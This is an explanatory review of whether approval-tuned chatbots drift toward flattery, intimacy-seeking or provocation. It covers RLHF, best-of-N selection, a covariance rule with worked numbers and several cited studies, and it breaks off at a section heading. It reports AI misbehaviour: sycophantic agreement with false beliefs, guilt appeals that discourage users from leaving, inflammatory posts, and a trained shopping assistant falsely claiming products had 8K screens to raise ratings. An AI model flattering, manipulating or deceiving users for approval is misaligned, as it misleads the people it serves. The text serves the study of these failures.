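# Whether chatbots tuned on user approval drift toward flattery, intimacy or provocation

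## What approval tuning is and what counts as drift

Approval tuning means training a chatbot, or choosing among its replies or versions, to raise some measured sign that users like it. That sign, the approval signal, can be a thumbs-up click, a heart, a star rating, a longer conversation or a return visit the next day. Developers rely on such signals because nobody has written a formula for a good conversation. Drift is a change in behaviour that approval tuning causes but the developer did not intend, such as a new habit of flattery, intimacy-seeking or provocation.

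Suppose a user writes, "I'm quitting my job tomorrow to open a bakery. My sister thinks I'm being reckless. What do you think?" A flattering reply would be "Honestly, this is brilliant. You have exactly the instincts a founder needs." An intimacy-seeking reply would be "I've been thinking about you all day, and I love that you told me before anyone else. Don't go yet." A provocative reply would be "Your sister is a coward, like everyone who dies at a desk. Post that where she can see it." A plainer bot might ask how many months of rent the user has saved, and that question could easily get fewer thumbs-up clicks than any of those replies.

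### Flattery, intimacy-seeking and provocation

Flattery, which most research calls sycophancy, is agreeing with, praising or validating the user more than the facts or merits support. Papers differ in how broadly they define it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) count only agreement with a false belief. They use prompts in which the user states or hints at something untrue, and measure the share of replies that endorse the error. This is easy to score, but it misses the bakery reply, because "this is brilliant" is not false in the way a wrong sum is. Shapira and colleagues note that other researchers also count emotional validation, uncritical moral endorsement, avoidance of pushback and praise that exceeds the merits of the work. The broader definition matters because much of what people ask a chatbot has no correct answer to check against, but it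 relies more on the scorer's judgement.

Intimacy-seeking is acting to build a personal bond. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, call it "relationship-seeking" and divide it into two groups of behaviour. The first is humanlike cues, including personality, humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. The second is relationship-building, such as gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. Because the first group includes humour and personality, a high score can reflect ordinary friendliness as well as claims to have missed the user. Intimacy-seeking also includes discouraging goodbyes. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes companion apps that answer a farewell with guilt appeals or hints that the user will miss something. The bond can also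 escalate in small steps. One participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study of companion users, recalled that her companion had ended an essay by thanking "my human partner". When she asked what it had just written, the bot asked whether she would be willing, and she agreed to a romance.

Provocation is saying inflammatory, hostile or divisive things that draw a reaction. It can overlap with flattery. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains why the company withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that April, lists "fueling anger" among the model's sycophantic behaviors. A bot that eggs on an angry user is siding with that user, which is flattery. The same words are provocation when their hostility draws a reaction from readers, including the people under attack. The bakery reply about the cowardly sister could be either or both,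 depending on who sees it.

### How developers build a chatbot

Every chatbot begins as a base model, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing in a stage called pre-training. A base model can continue almost any text and has no settled manner. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example replies, which at OpenAI come from people or from existing models. The choice of examples already shapes the chatbot's personality. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a bot for the companion app Chai on novels and other literature because standard dialogue data had produced bland replies.

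Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a set of prompts, each reply gets a score, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. When the scores are based on people's judgements, the technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a textbook account of it. A program can often score mathematics and code by checking the answer, but it can't check a conversational reply this way, so developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts how much people will like a reply.

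People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, as Lambert explains, so the classic training data for a reward model is a pile of comparisons. A common rule for turning comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean people should be evenly split. If A scores one point higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. If the people who compare replies tend to favor agreement, replies that agree will get higher fitted scores. Reward tilt is the amount by which the reward model scores replies with some trait above replies without it.

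A reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and hard optimisation against a stand-in tends to backfire. Lambert describes the usual course: the score keeps climbing while real quality peaks and then falls. Developers therefore limit how far the model may move. In the notation of Shapira and colleagues, training maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities for different replies have moved from those of the starting model. The number β sets the optimisation pressure. A small β keeps the model close to its starting point, and a large one lets it go further towards whatever scores well.

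A developer can also apply a reward model without retraining the chatbot. In best-of-N, the chatbot drafts N replies and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Lambert points out that the underlying model is unchanged, yet the user meets a different personality. If one draft in five flatters and the reward model scores every flattering draft above every plain one, the user gets flattery 20% of the time with N = 1, 59% with N = 4 and 97% with N = 16. Chai's developers used this method with N = 4. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, also drew four candidates at a time for Meta's assistant, but then trained the model on the winners, which built the preference into the model itself.

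### The approval signals

Signals differ in who gives them and in how long the developer must wait for them.

| Signal | Who gives it | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two replies | Paid annotators, or users to whom the app shows two replies | In weekly batches from annotators, at once from users |
| Thumbs up or down | The user | Right after the reply |
| Heart reaction | The user | Right after the reply |
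| Star rating | The user, when the app asks | Right after the reply |
| Retry (a request for a different reply) | The user | Right after the reply |
| Conversation length | The user, usually without meaning it as a rating | At the end of the session |
| Retention | The user, by coming back | Days or weeks later |
| Public likes and replies | Mostly onlookers | Minutes to days after the post |

A developer can buy as many annotator comparisons as its budget allows. Lambert puts a smaller contract at around $500,000, with deliveries over about six weeks. Unlike ordinary users, annotators work from detailed written instructions, so a developer can at least tell them not to reward empty praise.

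Clicks from users are free to collect but scarce. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's assistant get a heart. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, a chat tool for programmers, clicked a thumb on about 0.6% of turns. Chai asks for a star rating on 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings it receives are the maximum four stars. Praise in the user's own words is also rare. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found it in 1.25% of user messages and suggests this is because satisfied people often just leave. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that comments in later turns are often negative and seldom positive.

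The people who do click are a self-selected group, and *Who's in Charge?* (2026) warns that their conversations may differ from ordinary use. The paper examines thumbs data from Anthropic's assistant Claude, where 73% to 76% of ratings in October and November 2024 were positive. At Meta, hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and what the developers call "AI bonding", and users often left one to close a conversation. A reward model trained on hearts therefore learns much more about friendly goodbyes than about practical questions such as how to file taxes.

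Behavioural signals solve the scarcity problem, since every reply either keeps the user talking or does not. Irvine and colleagues labelled the last K replies before the user stopped as unengaging and all earlier ones as engaging. With K = 1, a reply counts as engaging if the user answers it. The labels are the same whether the user left out of boredom or because the problem was solved. Conversation length also depends on factors other than what the bot wrote. When the same developers delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

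Retention is the measure closest to what a business wants, but it is also the most awkward to train on. To measure it at thirty days, Chai had to keep the same users on the same bot for the whole month. Developers therefore look for an earlier signal that predicts retention. At Meta, a rise of ten percentage points in the rate at which new users gave heart reactions on their first day was associated with 8% higher odds that they were still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and enthusiastic users may both click more and come back more whatever the bot writes. Kirk and colleagues see a wider mismatch, because developers typically train models for approval in brief, isolated exchanges and then release them into months of use.

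### Who rates which kind of agent

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI answer questions and help with tasks. Companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai offer a friend, partner or fictional character. In both, the person talking to the bot is normally the only one who reads and rates its replies, apart from any paid annotators. The two kinds of product overlap more in use than in marketing. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults and found that a third had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Far more of them used general-purpose assistants for this than dedicated companion apps.

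Public bots post where others can read them, as the Grok account does when it answers users on the social network X. Thousands of people may see a post that one person prompted, and most of the likes and replies come from them. An insult that would drive a user away from a companion app can entertain this wider audience, and outrage raises the reply count as readily as praise does.

Paid annotators fall somewhere between the two, since they may be judging an answer to someone else's question. Lambert describes as unsettled whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the replies, a question prompted by the researcher John Schulman. The concern is sycophancy, since a rater who has just stated an opinion may enjoy hearing it repeated.

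### Four routes to a changed personality

Training is one of several possible reasons a familiar chatbot may suddenly seem warmer or ruder, though it is the one users tend to suspect. In the most direct form of approval tuning, the developer trains the model on an approval signal, usually through a reward model. Best-of-N sampling also counts when its reward model has learned from such a signal.

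The developer can instead leave the signal out of training and use it to decide which version to release. Before a launch, OpenAI runs an A/B test that gives the candidate model to a small number of users, and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Han and colleagues propose blocking any release that their heart-predicting model scores below the current version. This is best-of-N selection applied to whole models instead of single replies. Over many updates, it could change a model's personality a lot, even if no single update was meant to increase flattery. A company that says it uses feedback "only for evaluation" may therefore still be doing approval tuning.

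The system prompt is a block of instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation. Adding a few sentences to it can change a bot's manner within minutes without changing the model. OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery of its April 2025 update before it had restored the older model. On Chai, a "character" is one shared chatbot with a prompt that tells it whom to play, so two characters can differ sharply despite identical training. Writing a prompt is not approval tuning, but trying two prompts on live users and keeping the one that earns more hearts is, because the developer has used the signal to select a version.

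Finally, a bot adapts within a single conversation, because each reply depends on everything said so far. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) compared eight models with human supporters as users disclosed more or less about themselves. When disclosure deepened and then became shallow again, some models did not return to their earlier behaviour on measures of humanlike self-presentation and of isolating the user, even though nobody had retrained them. A user who has confided in a bot for an hour may well find it more intimate than a newcomer would, so a screenshot of that conversation is poor evidence about the effects of training.

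Approval tuning covers only two practices: training a chatbot on user approval and using that approval to choose between versions. A fair test has to hold the system prompt and conversation history fixed, because their effects could otherwise be mistaken for effects of tuning.

### What would show drift

Drift means that tuning caused the change, so showing it requires comparing the tuned model with the same model before tuning or with a less-tuned version. In the Meta experiment, Han and colleagues made this comparison by training three versions that differed only in the weight on the heart reward (0, 0.1 or 0.3) and randomly assigning users to them. Chai's tests also qualify, since they compared the same chatbot with and without a reward model. A behaviour that increases with each increase in the weight is stronger evidence of drift than a single before-and-after difference.

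The model as it stood just before approval tuning is a cleaner baseline for measuring drift than a raw base model. A base model barely behaves like an assistant, so comparing the finished product with it mixes the effect of the example replies with the effect of approval. Shapira and colleagues prove that the direction in which approval tuning pushes a model depends on how agreement and reward vary together among the replies the model already gives before that tuning.

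Much of the evidence cited for drift lacks this comparison. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, on a scale from 1 to 10, and found a rise of 0.95 points a year. Approval tuning may well be part of the reason, but newer models also differ from older ones in size, training data and their designers' tastes. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark of companionship behaviour, attributes the patterns it found in general-purpose models to instruction tuning, the fine-tuning stage in which a model learns from example replies. If that is right, some of the intimacy was there before users gave any feedback. Outsiders can seldom tell whether approval tuning caused such behaviour in a commercial product. As of 2026, Lambert writes, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, and the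 mix of human and AI judgements used in the latest models is unknown.

To count as drift, a change must also be one the developer did not want. This is sometimes easy to establish. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, so a more flattering ChatGPT has moved away from the company's stated aim. Companion apps are harder to judge. Chai's developers set out to build engaging bots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, so a warm manner is intended. If tuning teaches a bot to plead with users not to log off, the case is less clear, because the developers wanted longer conversations but may never have considered what behavior would produce them.

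## What theory predicts about the direction of drift

Approval tuning can make a chatbot more or less flattering, depending on which of its existing replies score well. Shapira and colleagues state this as a theorem that covers any measurable trait of a reply, but they apply it only to agreement with a user's false belief.

### The covariance rule

Take one prompt and all the replies a model might give to it before approval tuning. The KL-limited training objective has an exact best solution: multiply each reply's original probability by e^(βr), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. High-scoring replies become more common and low-scoring ones rarer. The effect on a trait is

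change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

where

- g marks the trait, for example 1 if a reply endorses the false belief and 0 if it does not;
- r is the reward model's score for the reply;
- β is the optimisation pressure, and e is the constant 2.718...;
- Z is the average of e^(βr) over the untuned model's replies;
- Cov is the covariance over those same replies, which is positive when replies with the trait tend to have above-average values of e^(βr).

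After tuning, the average of g equals the untuned model's average of g × e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the untuned model's average of g leaves the covariance of g and e^(βr), divided by Z. Because Z is always positive, tuning raises the average of a trait exactly when the trait and e^(βr) are positively correlated among the untuned model's replies.

For a trait that a reply either has or lacks, the formula becomes

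change in share = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / Z

Here p is the share of untuned replies with the trait, M₁ is the average of e^(βr) among those replies, and M₀ is the same average among the rest.

Suppose a user states a false belief and the untuned model agrees 30% of the time. Every agreeing reply scores 1.0, every correction scores 0.5, and β is 2. Then M₁ is e² ≈ 7.39, M₀ is e¹ ≈ 2.72, and Z is 0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 2.72 ≈ 4.12. The change is 0.3 × 0.7 × 4.67 / 4.12 ≈ 0.24, so agreement rises from 30% to about 54%. If the two scores are swapped, agreement falls to about 14%.

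Best-of-N follows a similar rule but uses a reply's rank instead of its score. The change is N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the model's replies that score no higher than the one in question. A reply that scores slightly higher than the others is therefore favored as much as one that scores far higher. If 30% of drafts agree with the user and agreement always scores higher than correction, best-of-4 returns agreement whenever at least one of the four drafts agrees, which happens 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76% of the time. If corrections always score higher, it returns agreement only when all four drafts agree, which happens less than 1% of the time.

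### When the untuned model is already sure

The factor p(1 − p) measures how much the untuned model's replies vary. It is largest when the model agrees half the time and zero when it always or never agrees. Tuning of this kind only reweights replies that the model already gives, so it cannot make a model endorse a belief it never endorsed before. In the worked example, a model that agreed 1% of the time before tuning would agree only 2.7% of the time afterward.

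Near-certainty is a weaker protection than it looks, however. With the same scores and β = 10, agreement would climb from 1% to 60%.

The model's certainty about how to reply to this user also matters, and it is different from its certainty about the fact. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They put multiple-choice questions to 13 saved versions of open models from five families and used the answer probabilities to measure how firmly each model held its correct answers. When the user said "I think the answer is X", naming a wrong option, before asking the question, the fully or partly post-trained models adopted that option on 12% to 52% of the questions they had got right. When the user said it after the model had answered, they switched on 61% to 100%. OLMo-2 gave up all its firmest answers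 at every stage after pre-training. Qwen2.5 Instruct was the exception, dropping about a quarter of its firmest answers and nearly all its least firm ones.

The same experiment limits how much of this behaviour approval tuning can explain. Every base model gave some weight to a claim in the prompt, and more if it came from a professor than from a stranger known to be unreliable. Base models largely did not cave to a bare "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", but models did after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. The later preference stage reduced the caving in the Tülu-3 family but increased it in OLMo-2. The theorem allows both outcomes, but Yao and colleagues could not identify which part of each training procedure was responsible.

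### More pressure can reverse the direction

Under weak pressure, agreement rises if agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections. Under strong pressure, e^(βr) weights the few best-scoring replies so heavily that comparing averages can give the wrong direction.

Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1. Nine in ten corrections score 0, and the tenth is clear and tactful enough to score 3. Agreement has the higher average score, 1 against 0.3, and at β = 0.5 the share of replies that agree rises from 30% to 34%. At β = 2 that share falls to 7%, because the excellent corrections now make up most of the replies. A few very high-scoring compliments could produce the opposite pattern, with flattery falling under light training and rising under heavy training. A developer who tests a reward model under light pressure and sees no increase in flattery therefore can't assume that heavier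 training will be safe.

These predictions describe an ideal case in which, as Shapira and colleagues assume, the reward model is fitted to unlimited data and training reaches the exact optimum. Real training falls short of that and can also lead the chatbot to replies that exploit errors in the reward model.

### Where the tilt comes from

If the reward model scores agreement too highly, the cause should be visible in the comparisons it was trained on. The informative comparisons are mixed pairs, in which one reply endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. A choice between two agreeing replies, or between two corrections, gives the model no information about agreement itself.

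For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that people prefer the agreeing reply. In a Bradley-Terry model, this probability corresponds to a score difference of ln(P / (1 − P)) between the two replies, and the mixed-pair bias is the average of this quantity over all mixed pairs. The bias equals the reward tilt exactly if people's choices fit the model, but otherwise the two can differ, even in direction. Shapira and colleagues construct a set of four replies for which the bias favours agreement by 0.32 while the fitted reward favours correction by 0.07.

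The bias can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons, because the logarithm gives heavy weight to replies that almost always lose. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies are mild and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so gushing that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons. The log-odds of winning are ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41 for each mild reply and ln(1/99) ≈ −4.60 for each gushing one, so the average is about −0.09 and the reward model scores agreement slightly lower overall. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen even when agreement wins almost every comparison.

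The exception matters less in practice than it may seem, because it holds only under weak pressure. In this example, agreement falls only while β is below about 0.1. Above that, mild agreement grows by more than gushing agreement shrinks, and at β = 1 total agreement has risen from 30% to 37%. Tuning changes the style of the flattery most, since the gushing replies nearly disappear.

The bias also favors whatever opinion the user expresses. Raters may prefer responses that agree with the user, whether the user attacks a policy or defends it. A dataset with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing prompts can therefore still train a reward model to score agreement highly.

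Raters may prefer a reply that confirms a mistake because they find it kinder, even when they know the user is wrong, or because they share the mistake and prefer the answer they believe. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the second reason, self-agreement, is important. They conjecture that a reward model will favor flattery more if its raters judged answers to their own prompts rather than to someone else's. If they are right, training on thumbs-up clicks should be riskier than training on comparisons by independent annotators, because a user who clicks is always rating an answer to their own message.

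They did not test the conjecture, but suitable data may already exist. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a set of more than 233,000 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in five countries. The same annotators chose among four replies to prompts the researchers supplied and to prompts they wrote themselves. One could check whether a person favours agreement more when the prompt is their own, provided the two sets of prompts contain similar claims.

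A company can also benefit from a chatbot that agrees with users even when raters have no preference for agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models a company that wants its chatbot to look reliable and users who check surprising answers more often than answers that match their views. Shading answers toward the user's opinion therefore reduces scrutiny and protects the chatbot's reputation. Teaching raters not to reward agreement would leave this incentive in place. If users checked every answer equally often, the flattery would disappear, but in the model the chatbot then exaggerates instead.

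### How common the tilt is

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models for a bias towards agreeing with the user. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or an objection, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. The bias was slightly greater for "Are you sure?" challenges than for wrong guesses. These scores also predicted how a separate model behaved under best-of-N, which generates N replies and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. As N increased, agreement became more common on prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less common where correcting replies had.

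The 30% to 40% figure is the share of prompts on which the reward model scored agreement higher than correction, however slightly, and not the share of answers that tuning makes sycophantic. On most of the other prompts, the reward model scored correction higher. The researchers obtained the replies artificially, by instructing the model either to support the user's stance or to put factual accuracy first, and the supportive replies may have scored well for their encouraging tone. Not every prompt contained a factual error, since one asked the model for its favourite colour and suggested blue.

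The three reward models in the test were small, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and commercial developers may use far larger ones trained on private data. The three gave similar results, but other reward models differ widely. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five public reward models on questions where each had preferred the right answer, and counted how often a user's wrong suggestion changed that preference. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, the rate was 55% for a DeBERTa model and 22% for Skywork-Qwen-8B. Larger models were not always more resistant, since AllenAI-Llama-8B, which also has 8 billion parameters, changed its preference on half of the questions.

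The human labels show a weaker tilt toward agreeable replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable the replies were in three collections of human comparisons. It then took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

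| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Volunteers comparing two anonymous models | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Paid annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Much of this preference was harmless, because people often chose agreement with a claim that was correct. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only inappropriate agreement, the gaps shrank to 2.3, 2.0 and 0.1 points. They conclude that the data do not support the simple story that annotators generally reward flattery. Even so small a gap might not be safe, since tuning can magnify it. In Chatbot Arena, when only one of the two replies agreed inappropriately, people chose that reply about 55% of the time. If every such pair had those odds, the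 Bradley-Terry score gap would be about 0.21, and tuning with β = 2 would raise inappropriate agreement from 30% to about 40%. This rough calculation ignores how prompts differ, but it shows how a slight preference among raters can become a noticeable tendency in the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied only the labels and did not train a model on them.

The prompts differ, even within one dataset. When Arena users made an invalid claim but sounded open to correction, the preferred reply was on balance slightly less agreeable, by 3.5 points. The author-coupling conjecture would also predict the contrast on moral claims, since Arena voters write their own prompts. However, Community Alignment's annotators also wrote many of their own prompts, so authorship cannot be the whole explanation. Pay, instructions and how participants were chosen may matter as much.

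### Intimacy-seeking under the same rule

The covariance rule is not specific to agreement, but Shapira and colleagues do not extend it to intimacy or provocation. The predictions that follow are therefore inferences from their formula and use invented numbers.

Tuning on user approval can increase intimacy-seeking only if the untuned model sometimes does it and the approval signal favours it. A general assistant that almost never claims to have missed the user should barely change with moderate tuning. A companion bot trained on novels, as Chai's was, will make such claims much more often before tuning. The same approval signal should therefore increase intimacy-seeking more in the companion bot, even if both groups of users enjoy affection equally.

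Raters seem to favour warmth slightly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analysed human preference data and found slightly more joy and love in preferred replies, and marginally more anger in rejected ones. Sentiment alone had limited influence on the choice, and a loving tone is much milder than a declaration of love. Someone asking about tax might well mark down a reply that opens with affection, while a lonely user might reward it.

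Rewarding conversation length causes stronger drift, especially at goodbyes. Suppose a user writes, "Good night, I'm off to bed." A plain "Sleep well!" gets another message 10% of the time, and "Already? I was hoping we could talk" gets one 40% of the time. If the reward is the chance of another message, the plea scores 0.3 higher. At β = 10, a bot would go from pleading at 5% of goodbyes to pleading at 51%. This can happen even if users dislike the plea, because they may reply out of politeness or guilt.

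Tuning on return visits could have the opposite effect. If pleading with users to stay annoys them enough that fewer return the next day, the bot should learn to let them leave. Novelty also matters. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the appeal of relationship-seeking replies faded over four weeks, a decline that feedback collected on the first day would not capture.

### Provocation depends on the audience

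Whether tuning makes a bot more provocative depends mainly on who reacts and how the developer counts their reactions. Suppose a public bot's plain posts each get 4 likes, while its provocative posts each get 3 likes and 6 angry replies. Suppose also that 10% of its posts are provocative before tuning, and that β is 0.2.

| How the developer counts | Plain post | Provocative post | Provocative share after tuning |
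|---|---|---|---|
| All reactions | 4 | 9 | 23% |
| Likes only | 4 | 3 | 8% |
| Likes minus angry replies | 4 | −3 | 3% |

All three rows use the same posts and readers and differ only in the counting rule. Depending on that rule, tuning either more than doubles the provocation or nearly removes it.

The same reward formula can make a chatbot more polite in private chats and more hostile in public. In a private chat, the person the bot insults is also the one rating it, so training should usually discourage provocation. In public, onlookers can outvote that person, and if replies count as engagement, even a furious reply from the person insulted raises the bot's score.

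Private chats could still drift toward provocation, because user ratings discourage only hostility towards the user. A user may enjoy hearing the bot attack someone else, such as the bakery owner's sister, who cannot rate the reply. Preferences about toxic replies also vary greatly with the setting. *Preference learning in shades of gray* found that people more often rejected the more toxic of two replies. However, *EvalTree* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena pairs in which an automated filter flagged only one reply as toxic, and found that voters preferred the flagged reply in 50.9% of cases and the other in 28.0%, with the rest tied. The unflagged reply was often a refusal, so many voters were probably rewarding a bot for doing what they had asked. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) likewise found that general Arena votes, unlike those in the other datasets it compared, do not appear to favour politeness.

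On a public network, tuning on user approval can teach a chatbot to flatter and provoke at the same time. A post that mocks one group may please that group's opponents, and when those opponents supply most of the likes, the bot learns to flatter them by provoking the group it mocks.

### Ratings that come too early

Even users who don't like flattery can train a model to give bad advice, because they rate a reply before they know how its advice turns out. A user who is told that a plan to open a bakery is brilliant can click thumbs-up that evening, months before the rent becomes a problem. The rating then depends on the outcome the user expects, and the reply itself shapes that expectation, so a chatbot can earn a high rating either by giving good advice or by making bad advice sound promising.

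*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A second language model played the customer, chose whether to buy, and compared the service it had received before learning whether the product was suitable. The researchers scored the real result as −1 if the customer bought an unsuitable product, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. As training continued, satisfaction rose while the real result fell below zero. In one case the trained assistant told a customer who needed an 8K screen that two products had one, though neither did.

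Liang and colleagues then had human participants test a model trained on immediate feedback. Participants rated it 3.74 out of 5 right after choosing, and 2.65 once buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements. The regret rate was 64%. Because a language model supplied the training feedback, the experiment doesn't establish how quickly real customers' ratings would produce the same deception. But it shows that a rating collected at the end of a chat can reward a false promise that the same person later marks down.

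### Who bothers to click

Users choose whether to click thumbs-up, so a reply that satisfies fewer people can get more clicks. Suppose a plain reply satisfies 700 of 1,000 users and a flattering one satisfies 500. If 2% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up after the plain reply and 6% after the flattering one, the plain reply gets 14 clicks and the flattering one gets 30. A developer who counts thumbs-up clicks per message will train towards the flattering reply, even though fewer people liked it.

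More users would not fix this, because at the same rates a hundred times as many people would give 1,400 and 3,000 clicks. The error could also run in the opposite direction, if people seldom click approval when a bot agrees with them but often do when it catches a serious mistake. The error arises when the trait changes how willing people are to rate, which a developer cannot detect from the ratings alone.

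Comparisons by volunteers have a similar weakness. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that Arena's data reflect people's decisions both to use the site and to vote. Some people also give feedback to steer the bot. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that, in two large collections of chat logs, user messages in exchanges that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than other messages. Many of these prompts tried to get around the model's safety rules, and the users praised the model to encourage it to continue with a harmful task.

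## Laboratory experiments that train models on approval

In a laboratory, researchers can compare the same model before and after training, but they usually have to simulate the user with another language model.

### What preference data reward

Much of the later work on flattery builds on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained on human feedback. When a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also praised a poem or an argument more warmly if the user claimed to like it.

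Those results could not show that human feedback was the cause, so the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of crowdworker comparisons. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people preferred a reply, with the other features held constant. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

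Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which reply people preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about six percentage points. People were also more likely to prefer truthful replies.

Sharma and colleagues then optimised replies against the reward model used to train Claude 2, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-N. As they optimised more, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also made a less sycophantic version of the reward model by showing it a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. Best-of-N with this version selected more truthful replies, which means the chatbot had been generating truthful replies that the ordinary reward model scored below less truthful ones.

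Later work has confirmed the preference for agreement but suggests it is smaller and less uniform. The regression counted agreement with users whether they were right or wrong. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the two, the preferred replies in HH-RLHF were only slightly more likely than the rejected ones to agree inappropriately. They also found that the overall preference for agreeable replies was larger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3 points versus 7.8) but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9 versus 12.5).

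### How much the preference stage adds

Many researchers took the 2023 results to mean that preference training is the main source of flattery. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this on three small open models whose developers had published a copy after each training stage. They used three tests, and a higher score means more sycophancy on each:

- The pushback test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user objects.
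- The opinion test measures how often a model sides with a user who has described their own views. A score of 50% would be neutral.
- The advice test measures how often a model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

| Test | Model | Base model | After example replies | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
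| Pushback | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Advice | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

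Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On the advice test, nearly all of the increase came by the end of supervised fine-tuning on example replies. The largest late increase was 11.7 points, for OLMo 3 on the opinion test. It came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

Yang and colleagues also looked for flattery in the training data. They identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes agreeing from disagreeing answers, and confirmed that strengthening it generally made the models more sycophantic. Within the preference pairs, the chosen replies activated this pattern more than the rejected ones in all three model families. But the preference data did not consistently activate it more than the example replies did, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many example replies.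 The preference data therefore favoured agreement but could add little to the effect of the example replies.

They ran the same measurement on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which takes its preferences from Reddit upvotes. This dataset scored lower than the models' own training data. This suggests that Reddit comments are less flattering than chatbot replies, but it doesn't show whether upvotes favour the more flattering of two comments.

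The results don't fully rule out approval tuning as a cause of flattery. Larger commercial models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example replies, so some of the flattery in the example stage may come indirectly from approval tuning. The three models are also small, and they had a single round of preference training, unlike a product that retrains repeatedly on its users' clicks.

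### Repeated training on simulated thumbs-up clicks

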